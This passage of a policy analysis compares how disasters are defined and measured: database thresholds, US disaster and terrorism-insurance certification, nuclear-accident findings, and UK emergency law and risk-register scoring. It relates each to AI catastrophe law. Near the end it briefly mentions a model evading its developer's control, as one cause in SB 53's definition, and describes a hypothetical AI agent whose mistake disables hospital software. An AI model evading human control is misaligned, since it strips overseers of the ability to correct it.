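Heat is the clearest example of a hazard that disaster databases miss. EM-DAT's *A Hot and Stormy Year* (2025), which used data as of 8 April 2025, reported 16,753 deaths from 393 disasters in 2024. *The 2024 Emergency Events Database Archive* (2026) put the same year's deaths at 89,030. Of these, 62,557, or 70%, came from one late addition, an estimate of deaths from heat in Europe. Adding that estimate to the earlier total would make it almost five times as large. The two totals also cover different hazards. For example, the earlier one left out epidemics.

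The added figure is very close to the 62,775 deaths in ISGlobal's *Over 62,700 Deaths Associated with Record-breaking Heat During the Summer of 2024* (2025). ISGlobal, a health research institute in Barcelona, led a study that covered 654 regions in 32 European countries from 1 June to 30 September. The regions had a combined population of 539 million, according to TerraDaily (2025).

Researchers have to find most heat deaths statistically. As a simplified example, if a region normally has 100 deaths a day in July but has 115 a day during ten very hot days, the excess is 15 × 10 = 150 deaths. Doctors may have recorded each of them as a heart attack or a stroke, so newspapers have no list of 150 victims to report. Finding the excess requires good records of all deaths and a sound estimate of how many to expect.

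The deaths in the European estimate were missing because nobody had yet attributed them to the heat. The estimate is more than 6,000 times the threshold of ten deaths, and lowering the threshold to one would not have helped the staff find those deaths any sooner. A law with a casualty threshold would face the same difficulty if a product slightly raised the death rate among millions of users.

Many poor countries don't register deaths well enough for this kind of study. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* says that heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa often go unnoticed, and that 32% of the 275 heatwaves on record between 2000 and 2024 occurred in only seven countries. The weak coverage of Africa is better evidence of a gap than the 32% figure, because the seven countries include India, Pakistan, the United States and Japan, and together have more than a quarter of the world's people.

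Droughts raise a similar problem, because they usually kill indirectly and over a long time. A child left malnourished by a crop failure may die of an infection months later. EM-DAT's staff acknowledge that the database misses drought deaths for this reason. It also tends to miss deaths from disease after a flood, which sometimes outnumber drownings. The UN definition explicitly covers disasters that emerge gradually, such as droughts and sea-level rise, but the deaths they cause are still hard to count.

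### Small events and missing losses

Small events, by contrast, are missing because they fall below the threshold. Suppose a mountain district has 40 landslides in ten years that kill five people each, and one that kills 50. EM-DAT's staff would record only 50 of the 250 deaths unless some of the smaller landslides met another criterion.

Delforge and colleagues found a trace of this effect in the database itself. They grouped its disasters from 1900 to 2023 by number of deaths and added up the deaths in each group. The total for disasters with fewer than ten deaths was far below the total for those with 10 to 19. A sudden drop at the entry threshold is much more likely to come from the rule than from nature. But we can't tell from the drop how many deaths are missing, because we can't tell from the database how many small disasters there were.

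Data on financial losses are even patchier. Of the 15,560 records in a January 2024 download used in EM-DAT's user tutorial, about 80% have a figure for deaths, 20% for total economic damage, and only 4% for insured damage. A blank doesn't mean zero damage. Reinsurers supply much of the information about economic losses, and they know most about places where people buy insurance. Adding up the damage column will therefore understate losses everywhere, and probably most in Africa.

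The usual thresholds are too low for epidemics. An outbreak of 100 measles cases would meet them, and monitoring every outbreak of that size worldwide is impractical. *What makes an epidemic a disaster* surveyed 21 specialists, mostly in infectious disease surveillance, and followed the survey with discussions with disaster experts. The specialists agreed that epidemics should count as disasters but found it hard to set a threshold. They suggested different criteria for different pathogens and thought that disruption to society, especially to health care, should matter. The sample was small, but the specialists' view is close to the UN definition.

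### The case for thresholds

DesInventar, a database to which countries contribute their own records, has effectively no entry criteria, according to *Disaster records* by GFDRR, a disaster-risk programme at the World Bank. It therefore includes many small disasters that EM-DAT's criteria would exclude, and it gives losses for districts as well as whole countries. But contributions are voluntary, and Delforge and colleagues describe its coverage as uneven across places and years.

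Suppose two neighbouring countries have the same landslides. Officials in one log every damaged roof and record 5,000 events, while those in the other rely on newspapers and record 50. The first country appears to have 100 times as many disasters. If researchers count only landslides that killed at least ten people, which newspapers in both countries would probably report, they might find 12 in each. This threshold excludes most of the first country's data but makes the comparison fair.

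The same reasoning applies to comparisons over time. The number of disasters in EM-DAT rose steeply between the 1960s and the 2000s, and Delforge and colleagues cite studies that attribute most of the rise to better reporting of events with few deaths. To get a more reliable trend, they suggest leaving out the years before 2000 or removing low-fatality events, which amounts to using an even higher threshold.

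Cost is also a factor, because staff at the centre in Brussels still check the sources and choose the figures by hand, and the centre lost its long-standing American government funding in early 2025. Delforge and colleagues credit the database's survival for more than 35 years partly to its simple design and its reliance on information that is easy to obtain.

These are good arguments for using a threshold to track whether earthquakes or floods are killing more people than they used to. They are much weaker for comparing floods with heat, because newspapers usually report flood deaths within days, while the count of heat deaths may depend on whether a research team has studied that summer.

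## Definitions that depend on an official decision

One of EM-DAT's entry criteria is a declaration of emergency, so a government's decision can put an event in the database. Several laws similarly make relief money, insurance payments or emergency powers depend on an official determination, a decision by a named authority that an event meets the legal definition.

### Major disasters in the United States

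The Stafford Act, the main American disaster law, covers any natural catastrophe and any fire, flood or explosion "regardless of cause". The text on GovInfo defines such an event as a "major disaster" if, "in the determination of the President", it does enough damage to warrant federal help on top of what states, local governments and relief organisations can provide.

Before the president can make the declaration, a state governor or the chief executive of a tribe must ask for it and certify that the governments there are overwhelmed, according to FEMA's *Stafford Act*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency. In some circumstances, the president may declare a lesser "emergency" without a request. The president then decides whether to grant a request, and another agency page, FEMA's *How a Disaster Gets Declared*, describes declarations as solely at the president's discretion.

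When FEMA's staff advise the president, they mainly compare the damage to public infrastructure with the state's population, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism*. If their indicator were $2 per resident, a round figure for illustration, a flood that did $10 million of damage to roads and bridges would meet it in a state of 5 million people or fewer.

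| | Small state | Large state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 600,000 | 39 million |
| Damage needed to reach $2 per resident | $1.2 million | $78 million |
| Damage per resident from the flood | $16.67 | $0.26 |

The small state easily passes and the large one falls far short. The test is a rough measure of a state's capacity to cope, since 39 million taxpayers can repair a few bridges without help. It works less well if all the damage is in one poor county of the large state.

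The indicator also does not count deaths. If a nerve agent attack on a subway killed 300 people, the public repair bill might be $500,000 for cleaning the station, which is under $2 per resident even in the small state. The Congressional Research Service warns that terrorist attacks with many deaths and little damage to infrastructure may fail this test. Such attacks may not meet the legal definition either if there is no fire or explosion. Until Congress amended the Act in 1988, the list of causes ended with "or other catastrophe" (old text on Justia), so the definition could cover almost any cause.

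A cyberattack or the deliberate release of a pathogen, both central to California's SB 53, could therefore fall outside the American definition of a major disaster. But a president who wants to help can interpret the definition broadly. In 2020 President Trump declared Covid-19 a major disaster in every state, although the virus had not damaged any infrastructure.

American law has a separate term for worse events. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 defines a "catastrophic incident" as a natural or man-made disaster with extraordinary levels of casualties, damage or disruption, and mentions effects on the economy and national morale. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but this vagueness probably does little harm because the term mostly guides federal planning.

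### Certifying an act of terrorism

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers generally stopped covering terrorism. Many businesses need that cover to get a mortgage, and by one industry count nearly $16 billion of building projects were delayed or cancelled for lack of it. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, which don't have to buy it, and the federal government shares the largest losses.

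None of this sharing happens unless the Secretary of the Treasury certifies the event. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, describes two tests:

- The event must be a violent or dangerous act, committed to coerce the American population or influence the government by coercion, and it must cause damage in the United States or certain places outside it.
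- It must cause at least $5 million of insured losses in the types of insurance that the Act covers.

The Secretary must also consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary cannot certify an act below the $5 million minimum and still has to decide whether to certify one above it.

A second threshold governs the federal money. The government pays nothing unless total insured losses exceed $200 million. Above that, each insurer first bears a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible types of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. Suppose a certified attack costs the industry $3 billion, and one insurer with $500 million in premiums loses $400 million:

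- its deductible is 20% of $500 million, or $100 million;
- the government pays 80% of the remaining $300 million, or $240 million;
- the insurer bears the deductible plus the last $60 million, or $160 million in all.

Insurers and the government together cover no more than $100 billion a year. In some cases the Treasury must recover part of the government's share through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies.

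If an attack cost insurers $50 million, the Secretary could certify it, but no federal money would follow. Certification would still affect which businesses were paid, because many insurance policies define terrorism as an act the Secretary has certified. Insurers would pay businesses that had bought terrorism cover and could refuse those that had declined it. The same applies to any attack with insured losses between $5 million and $200 million.

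### The Boston Marathon bombing

The Secretary of the Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013 as an act of terrorism under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, although hardly anyone doubted that it was terrorism. Two brothers set off bombs near the finish line, killing three people and injuring hundreds.

The reason was that insured losses fell below the $5 million minimum. Massachusetts officials put losses in eligible types of insurance at $2.1 million, according to GAO, while Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing* gave a figure of about $2.5 million, also from state officials. Deaths and injuries counted toward the minimum only through any insurance claims they produced.

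At the time, nobody outside the Treasury could be sure of the reason, or even that officials were considering the question. The Treasury reviewed the bombing internally without announcing the review or its end. The last public statement came in September 2014, 17 months after the attack, when a spokesperson said that the Secretary "has not determined" that there had been an act of terrorism under the Act, as Claims Journal (2023) recalled. The statement left unclear whether the Secretary had decided against that finding or was still considering it.

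The effect of the lack of certification on policyholders depended on what cover they had bought. A lawyer told Risk & Insurance that it was "a win for policyholders, particularly small businesses", because certification would have triggered the terrorism exclusions in their policies. But WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, reported on a policyholder named Geyer who had terrorism cover. His $9,000 claim failed because there was no certified act of terrorism, and he cancelled the cover.

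The two accounts are compatible. A business without terrorism cover could claim under its ordinary policy as long as the bombing remained uncertified. A business that had bought terrorism cover, and whose ordinary policy presumably didn't cover its loss, got nothing for the extra premium.

Insurers that waited for the Treasury's decision could also miss the deadlines that policies and some state laws set for paying claims, while those that paid without waiting might pay claims they didn't owe. Reinsurers often pay only once the insurer has paid, and some reinsurance contracts also define terrorism by certification, so the uncertainty could extend to reinsurance. Four of the five insurers that GAO interviewed raised concerns about whether to pay claims. GAO chose the five to reflect a mix of sizes and types of business, and they can't be taken to represent the whole industry, but the difficulty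 follows directly from the wording of the policies.

The Risk and Insurance Management Society, which represents corporate risk managers, wanted a deadline of 60 to 90 days, according to Insurance Journal's *Boston Bombing Lesson* (2015). Seven of the nine public comments the Treasury received in a study of the process also favoured a timetable. The Treasury declined to set one, arguing that the circumstances of attacks vary widely and that a "rigid" timetable could prevent the Secretary from gathering accurate information.

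The rules that followed in 2016 set deadlines for some steps. For instance, the Treasury must announce a formal review within 30 days after the Secretary begins it. But there is no deadline for beginning one, and officials can drop a case during their internal review without telling anyone.

Britain is stricter about timing. The British Treasury has 21 days to decide once Pool Re, the mutual reinsurer that runs the country's terrorism insurance scheme, asks for a formal review. The limit was 10 days until 2015, when officials extended it to give the police time to establish whether an attack was terrorism. The change suggests that the American worry about haste has some basis, and that the way to fix a deadline that is too short is to lengthen it.

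GAO concluded that the Treasury might again say nothing publicly after an attack like the one in Boston, and recommended that it announce when it is considering an event for certification. The Treasury agreed. Homeland Security officials, whom the Treasury is supposed to consult, understood their role differently from the Treasury, so GAO also recommended written agreements. As of early 2020, more than 17 years after the Act was passed, the Treasury had not certified any event or paid any claim under it.

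The programme expires on 31 December 2027 unless Congress renews it, as it did in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. More than a year before an expiry date, most insurers start filing conditional exclusions, which limit terrorism cover if the Act lapses. If they follow that pattern again, many will file before the end of 2026. In the sample that GAO reviewed, the exclusions capped cover for an attack at $25 million in losses and removed cover for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons completely. The programme therefore affects what cover businesses can buy, although it has apparently never paid a claim.

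### Three Mile Island

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. Congress later added a special category, the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and left it to the federal nuclear regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to decide whether an accident belongs in it. The Commission must find both of two things:

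- a substantial release of radioactive material, or substantial radiation, beyond the site of the plant;
- substantial damage to people or property beyond the site, either already done or probable.

If the Commission finds both, the companies involved lose several of their usual defences in court. In particular, victims no longer have to prove that anyone was negligent. The trigger doesn't decide how much a victim receives, or even whether the accident caused a particular illness. It makes one part of the victim's case much easier. (Some writers have proposed a similar trigger for AI accidents.)

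The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", although it was the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

The Three Mile Island accident destroyed the reactor, but most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. Damage within the site doesn't count under either of the definition's tests, however expensive it is. Engineers would readily call it the worst American nuclear accident, and the Commission could agree while still finding that the harm to the neighbours was too small to meet the definition.

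Residents could still sue after the finding, but without the defendants automatically losing their defences. They couldn't challenge the finding either, because Congress made the Commission's decision final and barred the courts from reviewing it. This rule settles the question quickly once the Commission decides, but it also means that a mistaken finding would stand.

### Emergencies in the United Kingdom

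The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has the broadest of these definitions. It defines an "emergency" as an event or situation that "threatens serious damage" to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare covers loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption to communications, transport, health services, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The Act sets no numerical threshold and doesn't define "serious".

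Because the test is a threat of damage, an emergency can exist before anyone is harmed. The cause hardly matters. A software failure that threatened to cut off the country's supply of money for a week would surely qualify, whether or not an AI system caused it.

Under Part 1 of the Act, which deals with local preparation, an emergency need only threaten "a place" in the United Kingdom. Police forces, fire brigades, ambulance services and other organisations must have plans for emergencies. Under *The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (Contingency Planning) Regulations 2005* (2005), each plan must include a procedure for deciding whether an emergency has occurred. The procedure must identify who decides, how they decide, whom they should consult first and whom they should tell afterwards.

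The person making the decision also has to consider whether the organisation could deal with the event without redeploying its resources or getting more. This is again a test of capacity to cope, but it applies to each organisation separately, so two organisations could properly reach different answers about the same event. For example, a coach crash with 40 injured passengers might overwhelm a small ambulance service while the police force in the same county handles it with the officers already on duty.

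The consequences are far more serious under *Part 2 Emergency powers*, which requires a threat to the United Kingdom, one of its four nations or a region. The monarch can then make emergency regulations, in practice on the advice of ministers, according to the explanatory notes to the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2004). If even that would take too long, a senior minister can make them directly. The regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can, including confiscating property without compensation, banning travel and overriding other laws.

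Parliament kept the definition loose but restricted the measures ministers can take. Ministers can act only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, and the measures must be necessary, urgent and proportionate. The measures can't introduce conscription, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act, and any new offence can carry at most three months in prison. They lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones.

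No government has ever used these powers, even during Covid-19, which threatened nearly everything on the list. According to the UK Police Law Blog, Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told Parliament in March 2020 that the Act would not have worked because the government had known about the problem early enough. Covid-19 was plainly an emergency, but the Act sets further conditions, and his objection seems to have concerned urgency. Ministers had time to ask Parliament for a separate law, which it passed within days.

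The government is now reviewing the Act. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a consultation that closed on 4 October 2026, asked whether the definition matches people's understanding of an emergency and whether the conditions on emergency powers are still appropriate. The official Covid-19 inquiry had recommended considering whether Part 2 could provide a temporary framework early in a serious emergency, until Parliament passed more specific legislation. The review should report in March 2027 and aims at "targeted changes", according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The previous review, *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (Cabinet Office, 2022), also recommended amending the Act, so a new definition is possible, but there is no particular sign of one.

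### What discretion is good for

Legislators can't list every kind of catastrophe in advance. The Stafford Act lists the disasters that Congress had in mind, and pandemics aren't among them. The president's discretion over what to treat as a natural catastrophe filled this gap. British legislators avoided the gap by barely restricting the cause, but they then had to set much tighter limits on which consequences qualify.

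Discretion also lets officials act before the harm is complete. If a dam is about to fail, a minister who can act on a threat can order an evacuation, whereas under a rule based on deaths, the minister would have to wait until the valley floods.

A definition that depends on an official decision can leave claimants uncertain even when the legal answer is simple. Losses from the Boston attack were less than half the minimum for certification, so the Secretary could not have certified it. Businesses and insurers still spent well over a year unsure of their position, mostly because the Treasury was not required to tell them anything.

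Political influence on these decisions is harder to assess. A president may be more willing to approve a request from a governor whose state matters in the next election, and a government may have its own reasons to use or avoid the word "terrorism". Neither Boston nor Three Mile Island is evidence of this, since the definition offers an ordinary explanation in each case. But the Stafford Act sets no numerical threshold that a governor could cite after a refusal, so it is difficult to prove favouritism or to defend an honest refusal.

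### Would an automatic number be better?

The obvious alternative is a numerical threshold. Congress could provide, for example, that any violent attack causing more than $5 million of insured losses counts as terrorism for insurance purposes, without certification. Businesses would know in advance what their policies covered. Similar attacks would be treated alike whoever was in office, and there would be no official to lobby. Investors in catastrophe bonds accept parametric triggers for much the same reasons.

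Insured losses take longer to measure than wind speed, which a weather station can report within minutes, because they have to be added up claim by claim. Insurance Journal's *Treasury Hasn't Determined Boston Bombing Was 'Act of Terrorism' Under TRIA* (2014) reports that the Massachusetts insurance commissioner was working from claims as of 24 January 2014, more than nine months after the bombing, although there were only 207 of them. An automatic rule would have produced the same result as the Treasury did, and claimants would still have had to wait for the count.

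Someone also has to estimate the losses. The risk managers wanted the Treasury to use insurers' own estimates, which would be quicker, but insurers could have an interest in a higher figure. If estimates for an attack ranged from $4 million to $6 million, the attack would count as terrorism at $6 million, and insurers could refuse to pay any business that had declined terrorism cover. If the lower estimate were used, they might have to pay those businesses under their ordinary policies.

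A loss threshold can't establish motive either. A man who blows up a warehouse and does $30 million of damage may be a terrorist, a business rival or the owner, and investigators need time to find out which.

These objections are weaker when the measurement is quick and hard to manipulate, and when the cause doesn't matter. A rule that released a modest amount of relief money as soon as an earthquake exceeded a certain magnitude would be easy to run. It might occasionally release money after an earthquake in an empty desert, but that mistake would be tolerable. A mistaken order to confiscate property or shut down a widely used product would be much harder to undo than an unneeded relief payment.

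For cases like Boston, a deadline would probably help more than changing the $5 million minimum. The Secretary could have 60 days to certify an event, with one extension for a stated reason, after which the event would count as uncertified. Officials would still judge motive, and the minimum would still exclude small losses. Some decisions would be wrong because evidence arrived after the deadline, but a shop owner with a $9,000 claim would know within a few months which policy applied and could then pursue the claim.

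## How national risk registers score catastrophes

British ministers can use emergency powers only once an emergency has begun or is about to begin, but officials have to decide much earlier which emergencies to prepare for. Many of the emergencies they worry about haven't happened on the scale they fear, so they write a scenario for each risk and score its likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5. They call an impact score of 5 "catastrophic".

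The scores come from the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The National Risk Register is its public version, and the latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. It has 95 entries, 87 of them standalone risks and eight of them linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026). The Cabinet Office's announcement of the new edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, describes the register as a planning tool that is "not intended to be a prediction of future events".

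### How a risk gets onto the list

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which writes the scenario and proposes the scores. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an older internal description of the method as evidence. At that time a risk broadly had to pass four tests:

- It had to meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or pose a serious threat to national security.
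- It had to have at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability, and that the country was vulnerable, was enough.
- It had to do enough harm to challenge central government.
- It had to have consequences that a more likely risk on the list didn't already cover.

The second test is very permissive. A 1-in-100,000 yearly chance is 500 times smaller than the 1-in-200 chance that European insurers must hold capital against. (In one place the document converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. The right figure is 0.001%.)

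Officials could also set a risk aside for later review because there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". A risk could therefore be missing from the list either because officials had good evidence that it was tiny or because they had hardly any evidence about it. The second possibility is a concern for a new technology.

### The reasonable worst-case scenario

Officials score each risk using a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, the current scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, officials assume that up to half the population falls ill.

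Departments describe the worst plausible version of each risk mainly so that different risks can be compared. If one department described a typical train crash and another described the worst imaginable flood, the flood would look more serious partly because the second department had chosen a more extreme scenario. Using the same standard reduces this problem, although departments can still interpret "plausible" differently.

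The likelihood score applies to the scenario, not to the whole category. Rivers flood somewhere in Britain nearly every winter, but a two-week flood in a large city is much rarer.

### Scoring impact

Officials score the harm in each scenario along seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. "Behaviour" includes public outrage and changes in how people act. They score each dimension from 0 to 5, based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm. In the older method, most dimensions had several indicators. Those for human welfare included deaths, casualties, evacuations and the need for temporary shelter.

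The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) gives the levels for three indicators as examples:

| Impact level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
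| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

Casualties include people who are injured or ill, or whose mental health suffers. The bottom two casualty bands both include 17, which looks like a misprint.

The 2026 edition seems to use the same scale, at least for its "moderate" rating, which matches level 3 in the table. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that this rating means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

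These levels differ widely from the thresholds in other definitions. A disaster qualifies for the EM-DAT database at ten deaths, which is near the bottom of level 2. An event that killed 51 people would meet the casualty threshold in California's SB 53, but Britain would rate it only moderate by deaths alone. The British threshold for "catastrophic" is higher because the government uses the word for a disaster that would strain a country of nearly 70 million people.

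From each level to the next, the upper limit for deaths also rises fivefold, while costs rise tenfold. At the bottom of level 1, one death scores the same as about £1 million of damage. At the bottom of level 3, 41 deaths score the same as £100 million, or about £2.4 million each. By level 5, the figure is roughly £10 million per death. Deaths therefore weigh more heavily against money in large disasters than in small ones, though it is unclear whether anyone intended this.

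Most of the scoring concerns harm within the United Kingdom, even when the event happens abroad. A famine that killed a million people on another continent could therefore get a modest score, unless it greatly affected British trade, security or diplomacy. This makes the register a poor list of the world's catastrophes, although the approach makes sense for planning for British emergencies.

Officials then turn the seven scores into one. In the 2023 edition they wrote only that the scores "are then combined". The 2026 guide is a little more specific, because it describes the overall impact as driven by the most severe consequences. The difference between that and a simple average could be large. Suppose that officials score a failure of the water supply as follows:

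| Dimension | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Essential services | 5 |
| Economy | 4 |
| Human welfare | 3 |
| Behaviour | 3 |
| Environment | 2 |
| Security | 1 |
| International relations | 0 |

The average is about 2.6, between limited and moderate, and the highest single score is 5. If the overall score mainly reflects the worst consequences, it should be close to 5. That seems right, because good relations with other countries do little to help a city without drinking water. In 2026, officials raised the actual entry for loss of drinking water to 5 after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than they had expected.

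Britain's risk register uses a broader idea of catastrophe than SB 53 does. A scenario with no deaths or property damage could still score very highly if millions of people lost water, phone service or hospital appointments for long enough.

### Scoring likelihood

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. The bands are:

| Likelihood score | Chance in the period |
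| --- | --- |
| 1 | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 25% |

The top band starts at only 25% because all the scenarios are fairly unlikely. As a result, officials describe the 5–25% chance of a new pandemic as "high" in the 2026 guide, although the same range is "highly unlikely" on the intelligence community's standard scale, which they also use. Both labels are reasonable, since a 10% chance is high for a pandemic even though it would be low for rain tomorrow.

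Departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, models and expert judgement. They assess malicious risks such as terrorism by weighing an attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, and express the result as a percentage so that an attack and a flood can appear on the same chart.

But the period is different. It is five years for non-malicious risks and two years for malicious ones, and this can change the score. Suppose a scenario has a 0.5% chance of happening in any given year, the same as a 1-in-200-year storm:

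- Over five years, the chance of at least one occurrence is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%, which scores 3.
- Over two years, it is 1 − 0.995², or just under 1%, which scores 2.

So a flood and a terrorist attack with the same yearly chance can appear in different columns, though they don't always. For example, if the yearly chance is 0.7%, the flood's five-year chance is about 3.4% and the attack's two-year chance is 1.4%, and both score 3.

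The reverse problem, where risks with different annual likelihoods get the same score, is probably more misleading. A flood with a 10% chance over five years and a cyberattack with a 10% chance over two years both score 4, but the cyberattack is nearly two and a half times as likely in any one year (about 5.1%, compared with 2.1% for the flood). The UK government wrote in 2023 that using one scale for both kinds of risk allows "like-for-like comparison", which is true only if the reader adjusts for the different periods.

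### Expert review and the matrix

The full assessment completed in autumn 2022 used 25,000 pieces of data. Experts from industry, charities, universities and government review the departments' work for missing evidence and inconsistent scores, and the departments have to respond to their challenges. Expert review also matters because a department has some interest in how its own risks score, since a high score might help it win money for preparation and a low one might spare it awkward questions about why it hasn't prepared.

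Officials then plot each scenario on a matrix of likelihood against impact. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the quantity. For example, a scenario with a likelihood score of 3 is roughly five times as likely as one with a score of 2. On a linear scale that extended to 5,000 deaths, all scenarios with fewer than 200 deaths would fall in a thin strip at the bottom of the chart.

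The position on the matrix depends a good deal on which scenario the authors choose. Here are two invented versions of a flood on the same river:

| | Milder version | Harsher version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 30 | 300 |
| Chance in five years | 10% | 0.5% |
| Impact score, by deaths | 2 | 4 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 2 |

Both versions describe the same river, and a hydrologist could accept the numbers in each. But the milder version is rated as more likely and less harmful than the harsher one, so the risk's position on the chart depends on which scenario officials consider plausible. They can publish separate scenarios when the impacts would be very different, as they do for some risks, but doing so for every risk would make the register unusable.

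Each score in the matrix has a confidence rating, and on the detailed pages of the 2023 edition, lines extending from a dot show the range in which officials think the true value might lie. For some sensitive risks, though, officials combine several scenarios into one entry and plot the average. If one attack scores 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, and another scores 3 for impact and 5 for likelihood, the entry appears at 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood, which matches neither attack. Averaging may be justified to keep the details from potential attackers, but the average shouldn't be used to judge how bad the worst attack could be.

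### An AI accident over two years or five

Suppose a company gives an AI model control over part of its computer network, and the model makes a mistake during a maintenance task and disables software that several hospitals depend on. Nobody intended the harm, so under the British method this is a non-malicious risk and the five-year period should apply.

In 2023 officials lengthened the period for non-malicious risks because they thought they could assess those risks with confidence further ahead. They kept two years for malicious risks because, according to the 2026 guide, such threats can change much more quickly. An AI accident is non-malicious, like a flood, but its likelihood may change quickly, like that of a cyberattack, because companies keep releasing more capable models and giving them more to do.

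This greatly affects the score if the chance is rising. For example, the chance of such an accident might be 0.2% in the first year and double each year, to 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6% and 3.2%.

| Method | Chance in the period | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two years only | About 0.6% | 2 |
| All five years, with the yearly chance rising | About 6.1% | 4 |
| Five years, assuming the first year's chance stays the same | Just under 1% | 2 |

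The last row shows the mistake to worry about. An analyst could follow the rules for non-malicious risks, use this year's evidence, and report a score of 2 for a risk whose real score is 4. Assuming that the yearly chance stays constant for five years causes little error for floods, because even climate change doesn't double that chance every year.

A five-year period is probably still better than a two-year one for scoring an AI accident, provided that the analyst estimates each year separately. Building spare capacity in hospitals takes longer than two years, so a score that covers only the next two would come too late to justify it. But the estimates for the fourth and fifth years would be little better than guesses. Officials could deal with this by publishing both the two-year and five-year scores, and a large gap between them would be a useful warning.

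Frequent updates would also help. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* was the first edition published after the government adopted a "dynamic" process, in which officials reassess risks more regularly. If the chance of an AI accident doubled each year, annual reassessments would catch the rise, though with less time left to prepare.

### AI as a chronic risk

The British government mostly doesn't score AI in this way, because it classifies AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem that gradually weakens the country's economy, security or way of life. Climate change and antibiotic resistance are other examples. Acute risks are discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as fires or terrorist attacks.

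UK officials used to assess acute and chronic risks through the same system. Under the method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, departments had to write the scenario for a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a specified period. This approach could work for some of AI's effects. For example, a department could estimate how likely it is that AI-assisted fraud will cost the country £2 billion more a year within five years, and then score that scenario.

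Officials dropped chronic risks from the classified assessment in 2022 and from the public register in 2023. They wanted the register to be more useful to the people who respond to emergencies. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, governments tend to deal with chronic risks through policy changes rather than an emergency response. The same page described AI as having implications for both chronic and acute risks.

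The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, uses the separate method and covers 26 risks. It explains that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual probabilistic assessment less effective. For example, a likelihood score can reflect the chance of at least one flood in the next five years, but it makes much less sense for AI, which is already here and whose effects have no clear start date.

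So analysts gathered evidence about the current state of each chronic risk, held workshops about how it might develop, and mapped its connections with other risks, instead of scoring it. The entry on AI focuses on frontier AI, which it defines as highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It describes biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, lost jobs, lower tax receipts and growing energy use, along with large possible benefits. It also mentions an arms race between countries as a longer-term risk. It gives no figure for how likely any of this is or how much harm it would do.

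The entry links AI to two kinds of acute event. People might use frontier AI to design biological weapons, and they might use AI to carry out more sophisticated cyberattacks. Both resemble parts of SB 53's definition. But the other cause in SB 53, a model that evades the control of its developer or user, isn't among the entry's examples of connections. (The government may well consider it in classified work, since it leaves some sensitive risks out of its public documents.)

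AI can still affect the scores indirectly. At every update, the owners of acute risks must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, appear in those events and make them worse. If AI makes cyberattacks easier, the department responsible for a cyberattack scenario should therefore raise the scenario's likelihood.

The likelihood bands are so wide that even a large effect may not change a scenario's score. Suppose a cyberattack scenario has a 1% chance of happening each year, and AI doubles that chance to 2%. Over two years, the chance rises from about 2% to about 4%. Both figures fall in the 1–5% band, so the score stays at 3, and comparing only the scores in successive editions would not reveal AI's effect.

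The chronic category suits harms such as lost jobs and biased decisions, which don't need an emergency response and so don't belong in a matrix of emergencies. It is a poor fit for sudden accidents that begin with an AI system and aren't attacks. These are acute events by the government's own definition, but the chronic entry doesn't score them, and the owner of a cyberattack scenario might reasonably regard them as outside their responsibility.

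### Digital resilience failure

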